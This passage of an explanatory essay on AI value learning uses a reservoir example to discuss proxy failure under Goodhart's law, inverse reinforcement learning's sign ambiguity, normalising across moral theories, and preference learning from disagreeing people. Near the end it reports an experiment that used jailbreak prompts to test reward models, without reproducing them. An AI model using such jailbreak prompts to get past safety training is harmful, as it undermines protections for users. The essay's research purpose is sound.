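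The robot can ignore the first condition because its two hypotheses are equally easy to satisfy and reward different squares, so it would choose the same plan using either the likeliest hypothesis or the mixture. The two can lead to different plans, as in the earlier example with a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −20.

Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to meet. Human preferences are complicated, and many learning methods favour simple hypotheses. At the lake, a list that contained only straight lines would leave out the preferences of residents who want the water exactly 4 metres higher. The agent would then fill or empty the lake whatever it learned about the residents.

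The fourth condition can change behaviour a lot even when returns diminish slowly. Armstrong has the robot earn 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1 on a square where it has already spent n turns, and makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. As long as each hypothesis has a nonzero probability, the best plan now returns to both squares infinitely often.

A compromise also helps if it earns enough across the two hypotheses. Armstrong adds a square that earns 0.7 under the left-hand hypothesis and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its expected reward is about 0.60 a turn, against 0.501 for staying on the left, so the robot goes there. But if the square earns 1.5 under the left-hand hypothesis and −0.1 under the right-hand one, its expected reward is about 0.70, and the robot goes there even though it does harm under the right-hand hypothesis.

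Readers of the post questioned how an agent would learn the exact rate at which returns diminish. One commenter worried that hypotheses with slowly diminishing returns would dominate the average because they assign the most utility to extreme levels. Armstrong answered that the agent should rescale them. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the argument applies only if the agent can't learn more about what people want. He thought that if it can, committing to a best guess is almost always worse.

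*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an essay responding to earlier claims by Armstrong, raises a more basic objection. If each hypothesis is somewhat wrong, a weighted average of them is also somewhat wrong, and a powerful agent maximizing that average could still reach outcomes where it fails. The essay also notes that a hypothesis's probability sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the outcome. Unless the true utility function has a probability above one half, the agent might sacrifice it completely to satisfy the rest.

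Armstrong replied that this is correct only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. If losing something important would sharply reduce people's utility, even a modest probability is enough to make the agent protect it. The lake example supports both claims. The straight-line agent drains the lake despite a 40% chance that θ = +1. But a 10% chance that people have a favourite level, with k = 0.05, is enough to make the agent keep 40 metres of water in the lake.

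### What does it help to know that a proxy will fail?

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks what an agent could do if it knew only that maximising its proxy would turn out badly. He writes the true utility as U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the proxy's error. If the agent considers W and −W equally likely for every possible W, the errors cancel and it maximises V. The straight-line lake is an example, with V = −0.1x and W = +x or −x.

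Suppose the agent also knows that people would be better off under some default policy than if it maximised V. Let C be how much more V the agent would get by maximising V than by following the default. For the default to be better overall, it must score more than C higher on W. This rules out more than half of the possible errors, because if a given W meets this condition, −W does not. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so in general the agent stops maximising V alone.

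Suppose the default is to leave the lake's water level where it is. Draining the lake gains 5 in revenue, so C = 5. Leaving it alone is better for the residents by 50θ, which exceeds 5 only if θ is above 0.1. If the agent knows that the default is better overall than draining, it can conclude that θ = +1, the only candidate value above 0.1, and it fills the lake for a total of +9.

But this knowledge was already about the direction. Armstrong observes that for every utility function U that suffers when the agent maximises a proxy V, a mirror image, U′ = 2V − U, benefits. In his example, a nail factory's proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. The mirror image of wanting nails is wanting twice the number of straight pieces of metal minus the number of nails. Nobody wants this, so he dismisses it. But the mirror image of wanting more water is wanting less, which residents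 with flooded cellars could reasonably want, so an agent can't dismiss it without evidence about the valley.

An agent may also learn little about other plans from knowing that a proxy fails at its maximum. One reply to the post argued that unless the agent knows something about the structure of W, it will find a different extreme plan with nearly as high a proxy score. Armstrong agreed: "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". The lake agent could infer more because value was assumed to change linearly with the water level, so if draining the lake is bad, lowering it at all is bad. Without that assumption, the agent could satisfy the restriction by leaving a puddle at the bottom.

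Another reply showed that an agent may not know when to stop even if it knows the form of the true utility. Let U = x + 2y, and let the proxy be x alone. The two variables draw on one pool of resources, so their sum can't exceed 20. At first x = 2 and y = 10, so U = 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the spare resources and raises U to 30, but raising x to 20 reduces y to 0 and lowers U to 20. If there had been no spare resources at the start, even the first increase in x would have lowered U. The right stopping point therefore depends on how many resources are spare and how much the missing variable matters, and an agent that knows only its proxy can't work that out.

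### Comparing units across hypotheses

All of these averages assume that a unit of utility means the same thing under every hypothesis. Suppose, with new numbers, that raising the lake by a metre costs 0.4 in money and that the residents value the extra metre at either +2 or −1 in money, at even odds. The expected value of raising the lake is

½(2) + ½(−1) − 0.4 = +0.1,

so the agent should raise it. Now measure everything in metres of water, so that a metre has size 1 under both hypotheses. If a metre is worth 2 in money, the cost of 0.4 is equivalent to 0.2 metres, and the total is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. If a metre is worth −1 in money, the cost is equivalent to 0.4 metres, and the total is −1 − 0.4 = −1.4. The average is −0.3, so the agent should not raise the lake.

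Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Switching from money to metres halves every number under the first hypothesis and leaves those under the second unchanged. Halving a utility function doesn't change which option is best, so the switch would be harmless if the agent were sure of either hypothesis. But when the agent averages over both, the switch gives the first hypothesis half as much influence on the result.

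The two-envelopes problem is a puzzle of the same kind. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If you call your amount 1, the other envelope seems to hold either ½ or 2 at even odds, an average of 1.25, so it seems you should swap. But after swapping, you could reason the same way and conclude that you should swap back. The mistake is to treat your amount as a fixed unit when it stands for more money in one case than in the other.

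At the lake, the right unit depends on why the residents might value a metre differently. If the agent knows how much money matters to them but not how much water does, money is the fixed unit and the right answer is +0.1. If it knows that they feel equally strongly about water in both cases but not how rich they are, water is the fixed unit and the right answer is −0.3. Rich residents might pay 2 for a metre because money means little to them. A survey that measures only what people would pay can't distinguish these two situations.

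There may be no fact about how the scales of different moral theories compare. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give an example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, but failing to do so is wrong under total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. It isn't clear how to determine which wrong is greater. Yet an agent that averages over theories has to put their scores on a common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* notes that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight.

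Cotton-Barratt and colleagues study statistical normalisation, a family of solutions that rescale each theory's scores so that some statistic is the same for every theory. The statistic could be the range from the worst option to the best, the variance, or the average difference between two options. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, includes a chapter based on this work.

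In the lake example, this makes the agent indifferent at even odds. After subtracting the cost, a metre of rise is worth +1.6 in money under one hypothesis and −1.4 under the other. For straight lines over the same range of levels, all three statistics depend only on how steep the line is, so each method rescales the two slopes to be equal and opposite, and they cancel. The same two hypotheses thus support raising the lake, not raising it, or having no preference, depending on the units.

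The methods give different results when the hypotheses have different shapes. Suppose the agent can choose among 61 whole-metre lake levels, from empty to full. Under the first hypothesis each extra metre adds the same value, and under the second it matters only that the lake isn't completely dry. Equalising the range makes the loss from a dry lake under the second hypothesis equal to the loss from going from full to dry under the first. Equalising the variance makes it about 2.3 times as large, because the second hypothesis values 60 of the 61 levels equally, so it starts with less variance and has to be scaled up more.

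Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance. They want to give every theory "equal say" and formalise this idea in two ways. Under reasonable assumptions, the first leads to range or variance and the second to variance or the average difference, so only variance fits both. They also prefer to normalise across all the decisions an agent might face, because normalising each decision separately can produce a cycle in which the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had in a certain sense failed, because it produced no clear winner.

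If one option scores higher than another under every hypothesis, it also scores higher on any average with positive weights, whatever scale the agent uses. This guarantee can fail if designers let the probabilities change too freely with circumstances. *Accounting for Context* (2026) studies agents whose confidence in different moral theories shifts with the context, and proves that a broad class of them can fail to prefer an action that ranks higher under every theory.

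Normalisation makes the most difference when one hypothesis involves much larger stakes than the others. In the earlier example, a 90% chance that θ = +1 and a 10% chance that θ = −20 led the agent to drain the lake. After normalisation the slopes are +1 and −1, their weighted average is +0.8, and the agent fills the lake. If the numbers came from theories with no common scale, normalising them is a sensible way to keep the decision from depending on an arbitrary choice of units. But if they are estimates of what the same residents stand to lose, the factor of 20 is evidence about the valley, and normalisation discards it.

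## Can an agent learn the direction from people's choices?

With even odds on θ = +1 and θ = −1, the straight-line agent drains the lake. It might do better by watching the residents' choices. Suppose the dam's owners sometimes let a resident choose between two water levels a metre apart. If the agent sees that residents usually pick the higher level, it has evidence that they want more water, but only given some assumption about how their wishes lead to their choices. We assume for now that the residents all want the same thing, because pooling the choices of people who disagree causes further problems.

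### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with plain imitation, using the example of an expert's routes through a city. An imitator learns which way the expert turned at each junction. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find out which features of a route the expert cared about, so that a program can plan routes the expert never drove. (A related method, inverse reward design, treats the designers' instructions as the behaviour to explain.)

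*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists independently arrived at much the same mathematics. In both economics and inverse reinforcement learning, a program typically tries out a reward function, works out how someone with it would behave, compares this with what people did, and adjusts the reward function. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A designer could safely guess that travellers want less traffic, but it's harder to guess whether they want more hills or fewer.

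The textbook calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A resident who always picks the option she likes better would choose the higher level whether θ was 0.1 or 10, so her choice reveals nothing about the size of θ. She might also choose it if θ was 0, since she would then like both levels equally.

### Choices with some noise

People don't always pick the option they like best. The usual way to allow for this is the noisily rational model, in which the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's value to that person and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. If β = 0, the person chooses at random, and if β is very large, the person almost always picks the best option. For two lake levels d metres apart, the model gives

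P(higher level) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βθd)).

With β = 1 and d = 1, a resident picks the higher level with probability 0.731 if θ = +1 and 0.269 if θ = −1. Each choice of the higher level therefore multiplies the odds that θ = +1 by 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72. Starting from even odds, three such choices give odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. A single choice of the higher level would have the same effect if the levels were 3 metres apart. If two residents pick the higher level and one picks the lower, two of the choices cancel and the probability is 0.731.

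An agent that maximises expected value acts after one choice instead of waiting for three. The mean weight is then 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.46, which is more than the 0.1 that the task loses with each metre. The agent therefore fills the lake, with an expected total of +3.6 and a 27% chance of a total of −11.

The noise can be explained in two ways. Someone who wants more water but picks the lower level may have made a mistake, or she may have had a reason that the observer couldn't see, such as a builder coming that week to repair her jetty. Rawat and Rust explain that economists take the second view, in which choices that look random to an outsider can be the best ones for the person making them. With suitable assumptions about the hidden reasons, both views lead to the same formula.

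The formula contains β and θ only as a product. A resident with θ = 2 and β = 0.5 makes the same choices as one with θ = 1 and β = 1, so the agent can't separate how much people care from how reliably they choose. A resident with θ = −1 and β = −1 also picks the higher level with probability 0.731, because a negative β describes somebody who usually picks the option she likes less. Researchers who use the model assume that β is positive, which allows the agent to learn the direction.

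### The same behaviour with opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem isn't specific to one formula. They describe a person by two things:

- The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants.
- The planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases.

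The person's actual policy is π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. The agent then has nothing more to learn from watching the person and only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R.

The negated planner, −p, takes a reward function, reverses its sign, and does whatever p would do with the result. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

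(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

So a person who wants the opposite of R, and pursues it in the opposite way, behaves exactly like the person who wants R. A resident who wants more water and is good at getting it makes the same choices as one who wants less water but reliably picks the option she likes least. Asking her doesn't solve this, because her answer is also behaviour. A resident who wants less water but always says the opposite of what she wants would also say she wants more.

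Inverse reinforcement learning has other known ambiguities, but they are milder. The scale of a reward function, for example, doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Some other ambiguities disappear if the agent watches a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But more environments don't help the agent learn the direction, because the two pairs match in all of them.

Every reward function is compatible with π, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The reversed pair is a more troubling alternative in the lake example, since it fits the behaviour and maximising its reward means taking the worst possible action.

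We can see the effect by giving the lake agent four hypotheses, in which the residents want either more or less water and are either rational (β = +1) or anti-rational (β = −1). Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.25. Three residents then choose the higher level.

| What the residents want | How they choose | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More water (θ = +1) | Rationally | 0.25 | 0.476 |
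| Less water (θ = −1) | Anti-rationally | 0.25 | 0.476 |
| More water (θ = +1) | Anti-rationally | 0.25 | 0.024 |
| Less water (θ = −1) | Rationally | 0.25 | 0.024 |

The agent is now 95% sure that the residents tend to choose high water, but the probability that θ = +1 is still 0.476 + 0.024 = 0.5. The mean weight is still 0 and would stay there after any number of further votes, so the agent drains the lake even though three people have just voted to raise it.

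### Why simplicity doesn't break the tie

An agent can't rule out that people are anti-rational just by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can turn a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R) by adding two minus signs, and we can go back the same way, so neither pair's shortest program can be much longer than the other's.

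The extra symbols might shift the odds slightly, but a programming language whose basic command is "find the worst option" would shift them the other way. The choice of language isn't evidence about what the residents want.

A preference for simplicity also favours explanations that nobody would accept. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of them:

1. The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
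2. The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The person loses 1 for doing what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any compatible pair is enough to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Each of these three explanations is π plus a few lines of code, so each is nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be. An agent that relied on simplicity would therefore take seriously the possibility that the residents vote out of habit and don't care about the water.

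The correct explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify where people's choices depart from their interests and by how much. For example, in one experiment, recalling the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are irrational also differ between cultures, and sometimes change when the same person thinks again. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't supply this detail. They offer this as a conjecture, because proving it would require a definition of the correct explanation, and having that definition would already solve the problem. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

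Their proofs require a "reasonable" programming language, because one could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest possible code, 0, and everything else is extremely long. Inventing that language would require already knowing the correct pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

### How much the agent could lose

An agent that can't rule out any reward function faces a limit on how safe it can be. The regret of a policy is the difference between what the best policy would have achieved and what this one achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Writing Reg(a, R) for the regret of the agent's policy a when people's true reward function is R, the theorem is that for every a,

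max over R of Reg(a, R) ≥ ½ · max over a′ and R of Reg(a′, R).

Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The lake example shows where the half comes from. If we count only the residents' welfare and not revenue, an agent that changes the level by x metres has a regret of 10 − x if they want more water and x + 50 if they want less. These add up to 60, so at least one of them must be 30 or more. The worst possible regret is also 60, which happens if the agent empties the lake when people wanted it full or fills it when they wanted it empty. By lowering the lake 20 metres, the agent makes its regret exactly 30 in both cases, which is the lowest it can guarantee.

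The same reasoning proves the general bound. The regrets of any policy under R and −R add up to the difference between the best and worst results under R, so one of them must be at least half that difference. An unknown sign is therefore enough to produce the bound, even if the agent can rule out every reward function except R and −R. But the bound describes the worst case, and an agent with good reason to think one direction is more likely can do much better on average.

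### One assumption about people

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. The agent needs a premise about what people want or how they choose that doesn't come from observing them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People make such assumptions all the time. We often agree about what a stranger wants or whether she has made a mistake, although we too see only her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity, and that their result is "no reason for despair".

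A single weak assumption is enough to determine the overall sign. For example, if the agent assumes that burns are bad and sees people pull their hands away from hot stoves, it can conclude that people are competent at avoiding what they dislike. If they are equally competent when they make choices about water, residents who choose a higher lake want a higher lake. The reversed explanation, that people choose what they dislike, would have to apply to all their choices together, which would mean that they enjoy burns, hunger and losing their keys.

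The agent's confidence that the residents are rational limits what it can learn from their choices. Suppose it is 90% sure that they are rational and gives a 10% probability to all of them being anti-rational. After residents choose the higher level three times, the probability that they want more water is 0.86. With more such choices, this probability approaches 0.9 but never exceeds it, because the agent can't be more certain of the direction than it is that the residents are rational.

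The limit disappears if the residents' errors are independent. Suppose each resident separately has a 90% chance of being rational. If θ = +1, a resident picks the higher level with probability 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.685. If three different residents do so, the probability that θ = +1 rises to 0.91, and with enough residents it approaches 1. The agent still has to worry about an error that everyone shares, for example because they all read the same misleading leaflet about the dam.

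Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, express an assumption about competence as a number. For each person the agent watches, someone specifies an upper limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The agent then discards every reward function under which any person's shortfall would exceed their limit.

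Suppose a resident at the lake takes control of the dam and raises the water by 8 metres. If θ = +1, she gains 8 when she could have gained 10, a shortfall of 2. If θ = −1, she loses 8 when she could have gained 50, a shortfall of 58. The agent can discard θ = −1 if the declared limit on the shortfall is 5, but it can't discard either value if the limit is 60.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set of surviving reward functions can only shrink as the agent watches more people. The set can become accurate even if nobody behaves well, provided that people make enough different kinds of mistakes to rule out each wrong reward function. However, the declared limits must be correct. If the resident wanted less water and misread the dial, a limit of 5 would make the agent discard the true reward function.

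The method also never rules out indifference, because any behaviour is optimal if every outcome is worth the same. Kim and colleagues therefore add conditions to pick out a more informative reward function.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the noisily rational model because methods that fit it to data tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often, even if people often do it badly. They construct cases in which such a method stays wrong by a fixed amount, while their own method can get arbitrarily close to the right answer. They tested their method on small grid worlds and on training language models, and the results agreed with the theory.

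### Why the sign of one quantity can stay open

Knowing that people are generally competent doesn't settle the direction of every quantity, partly because people can still be wrong about a particular thing. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which would lose only if Bob held the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him and thinks a big win would flatter him, and believe, based on his manner, that his hand is better.

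These two wishes are exact opposites, and Alice is rational in both cases. The cases otherwise differ only in how she judges Bob's hand. If we could see how she makes up her mind, we might be able to tell which wish she has, but only if we knew what each part of her reasoning referred to. An easier way to find out would be to watch her play when she knows Bob's cards.

The residents could make a similar mistake. Suppose they want dry cellars and believe that the river causes the flooding and a full lake would hold it back. If the flooding actually comes from the lake, they will vote for more water even though it makes them worse off. An agent couldn't detect this error from how they shop, drive or look after their children. If it trusted them about water because they were sensible about everything else, it would get the sign of θ wrong.

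The quantity may also have always changed together with something else. Suppose the dam company paid the residents for every metre it raised the lake. Their choices would then depend on the sum of θ and the value of the payment. If their choices fit a sum of +1, θ could be +1 and the payment worth 0 to them, or θ could be −1 and the payment worth 2. The agent would predict their choices correctly under either explanation as long as the payments continued. It would find out which was right only after filling the lake without paying anyone.

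The agent also can't learn the direction from choices in which the quantity never varied. If the lake was at 50 metres in every option the residents faced, their choices are equally probable whether θ is positive or negative, so the agent's odds don't change. A narrow range of options has a similar effect. If residents have only chosen between levels below 50 metres and always picked the highest, the agent can't tell whether they want the lake full or want it to stop at 54 metres.

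*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds a similar limit when several players respond to one another. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies can't always recover a player's exact reward function. The paper therefore aims for a reward function that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour, but shows that one such pair can be too little information even for this easier goal. At the lake, the agent might see how residents respond to one schedule of water releases and still not know what they want from a different one.

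### Why signs matter more than exact weights

If an agent can't learn everything about people's weights, the signs are usually the most valuable part to learn. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a similar result in prediction. The task was to predict how professors would rate 111 psychology students from each student's test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. When a statistical method chose the weights to fit past data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings on new data, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Putting the three numbers on a common scale and adding them up gave 0.48. The admissions committee's own judgements had a correlation of 0.19, though that comparison covered only 23 of the students.

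Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because they are unstable when data are scarce. Dawes reports that it may take 15 or 20 observations per quantity before fitted weights do better.

Adding the numbers up works only if each one is counted in the right direction, and in these studies people had supplied the directions. Dawes wrote that experts are good at choosing which quantities matter and at knowing the direction in which each one matters, but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors rated several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings barely predicted how long patients lived, and some correlated slightly in the wrong direction. A statistical formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

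Dawes's simplest model predicted couples' happiness by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, only two argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The weights were +1 and −1, and the minus sign came from common sense.

A small calculation shows how much the sign of a weight matters. Take three uncorrelated quantities on the same scale whose true weights are 3, 2 and 1. A score that gives each a weight of 1 has a correlation of 0.93 with the true weighted total. Reversing the sign of the least important quantity lowers the correlation to 0.62, and reversing the most important one instead lowers it to zero.

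The lake agent's choice also depends mainly on the sign of θ. If θ is +5 and the agent believes it is +1, it still fills the lake, but if it believes θ is −1, it empties the lake. However, Dawes used his models to predict outcomes, not to change them, so a score that works well for ordinary students or couples might fail at the extreme levels an agent could reach.

### Estimating the direction from examples

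Most methods in Dawes's tradition take the direction of each quantity as given. In *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data*, Minoungou, Mousseau and colleagues (2021) have tried to learn it along with everything else. They begin with an example like the lake. Vets have found that the amount of a certain substance in a cow's blood helps to diagnose a disease, but nobody knows whether sick cattle have too much, too little, or an amount between two limits. The vets do have many past cases.

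The method sorts cases into good and bad. Each criterion has a set of approved values and a weight, and a case counts as good if the criteria on which it has approved values carry enough total weight. For a criterion with an unknown direction, the approved values could lie above some threshold, below it, between two limits, or outside them. The computer searches for the combination of approved values, weights and required total that sorts the most examples correctly.

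Ouerdane (2022), one of the researchers, describes an earlier version that considered only the first two possibilities. It enters each criterion whose direction is unknown twice, once as if more were better and once as if less were better. Ideally, the algorithm gives the wrong copy a weight of zero. If both copies get some weight, the method keeps the one whose threshold is further from the end of the scale, because a threshold near the end has little effect on the sorting. With 250 error-free examples, the method was over 90% accurate.

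The version with four possibilities did worse. Minoungou and colleagues generated random sorting rules, used each to sort 200 cases, and checked whether the method could recover the rule. It sorted new cases correctly about 93% of the time. But with nine criteria, it identified the direction correctly only 55% of the time when one direction was unknown and 35% when four were, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures include only runs that finished within an hour, which in the hardest setting was 28 out of 100.

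The method also did better on criteria that mattered more. When one direction was unknown, it got that direction right 78% of the time for the most heavily weighted criteria and 44% for the least. A criterion with little weight rarely changes how a case is sorted, so the examples contain little evidence about it. An agent still can't safely ignore such a quantity, because a small weight per metre adds up over 60 metres.

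Minoungou and colleagues also tried the method on medical records from 898 patients, whom doctors had sorted by fitness for surgery. Blood glucose is dangerous when it is too high or too low, so the method should have favored a middle range. It instead learned that less was always better, and its rule sorted 99.4% of the patients correctly. Most of the evidence in the records supported that result. Every patient with high glucose was in the less healthy group, but some with low glucose were in the healthier group, and some with normal glucose were in the less healthy one.

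The researchers then removed the 97 patients who had normal glucose but were in the less healthy group. The new rule relied almost entirely on glucose and sorted 99.8% of the remaining patients correctly, but it still treated less glucose as better. The method found a middle range, from 0.93 to 1.18 grams per litre, only after they also removed the patients with low glucose from the healthier group. They could choose which patients to remove because they already knew the answer. An agent at an unfamiliar lake would see only a rule that was right 99.4% of the time, with no sign that the rule had the direction wrong at low levels.

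## What if people want opposite directions?

So far, the residents have all wanted the same thing, and the agent only had to find out what. In a real valley, some people would probably want more water and others less. There would then be no single θ to discover, so the agent would need a way to combine the residents' wishes as well as learn them.

### One score for everyone

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons pooled from many people, and the model gives each option a single score. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the fitted difference between two lake levels is

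r(higher) − r(lower) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of comparisons that the higher level wins.

Suppose residents compare today's level with one a metre higher. If half always pick the higher level and half always pick the lower, the fitted difference is 0, the same as if nobody cared, and the agent drains the lake. If 60% always pick the higher level, the difference is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Each extra metre costs only 0.1 in revenue, so the agent fills the lake. The difference would still be 0.41 however much the other 40% stood to lose. For example, if each metre is worth +1 to the majority and −10 to the minority, the average resident loses 3.4 per metre.

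Noisy choices reveal a little about how much people care, because those with less at stake pick their less favoured option more often. With β = 1, the same majority would pick the higher level 73% of the time, and the minority would almost never pick it. The higher level would win 44% of comparisons, so the fitted difference would be −0.25, which has the right sign. But if the two levels were 10 metres apart, hardly anyone would choose against their own preference, and the difference would be +0.41 again. The direction the agent learns therefore depends on which levels the survey offered. As *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out, a family of models that fits every individual's choices may still fail to fit those of the whole population.

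Some models treat opposite preferences as a difference in competence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) assumes one true reward and multiplies it by a factor that varies with the person's circumstances. The paper interprets a negative factor as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. If such a model took "more water in the lake" as the true reward, it would class residents who want less water because their cellars are flooded as poor judges.

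### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who made each comparison, on what date, and under which instructions. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

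They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. This ranking can differ from both the majority's choice and the highest average utility. In one of their examples, option A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But B beats C 90% of the time, so B wins 65% of its comparisons on average and the reward model ranks it first. Without C, the model would rank A first.

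People can also gain by lying. If everyone who prefers A falsely chose C over B, B's average would fall to 35% and A would win.

No other way of analysing the comparisons solves the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example that we can restate as two valleys:

| | Value of one more metre to half the residents | Value to the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
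| Valley 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Valley 2 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

The averages are the agent's two original hypotheses about θ. In each valley, half the residents choose the higher level, so even after unlimited comparisons the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of scores instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a variance for each option, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide range suggests that people judge the option differently. The statistic r² measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the options, and the method attributes the rest to hidden context.

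The researchers tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers. Half the labels showed which answer was more helpful and half showed which was less harmful, but the reward model wasn't given the standard used for each pair. The original prompts revealed the standard, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite one. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. This drop correctly indicated hidden context in the combined data.

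The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one. For harmless prompts, they measured how often it gave the higher score to whichever of two answers people judged more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
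|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten scores, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, using the bottom 1% point | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range penalised answers that were good by one standard and bad by the other. This caution produced the improvement, since the method did worse than the standard model when it used the mean score instead. The experiment used Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and tested only which answers the reward models preferred, not chatbots trained with those models.

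The method would be less useful if half the lake's residents always wanted more water and half always wanted less, because every pair of levels would get a 50:50 vote. The mean-and-variance version can fit those votes perfectly with equal means and any variances. It would also fit the votes of indifferent residents who tossed coins, and r² would be 0 in both cases.

### Better questions

More informative questions can distinguish some of these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three possible explanations for a 50:50 vote. Every resident may be wavering, the residents may hold firm, opposite views, or they may have no preference and be guessing because the survey forces them to choose.

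Asking the same person twice shows whether their view is firm. If the valley is firmly split, two different residents disagree half the time, but each resident gives the same answer both times. If everyone is wavering or guessing, two residents still disagree half the time, and one resident's two answers also differ half the time. Adding a "no preference" option then separates the people who are wavering from those who are guessing. The proof assumes that a person's first answer doesn't influence the second, although real people may remember what they said. The experiments use only artificial data.

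Even these questions can't distinguish the two valleys in the table, because everyone there has a firm view and nobody would abstain. The agent would learn that the residents are split, but it would need some measure of intensity to learn which half has more to lose.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine the means and variances in a model like the one above, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They add ratings of single options, labelling each answer by whether it passes a low bar and whether it passes a high bar. Suppose the bars in the valleys are at −2 and +2. Half the residents of Valley 1 would put an extra metre of water above the high bar, and half the residents of Valley 2 would put it below the low one. The agent could then tell the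 valleys apart, provided that all residents meant the same thing by each bar. That condition raises the earlier problem of comparing units, now between people instead of hypotheses. The experiments took the labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so they don't show how consistently people would use the bars.
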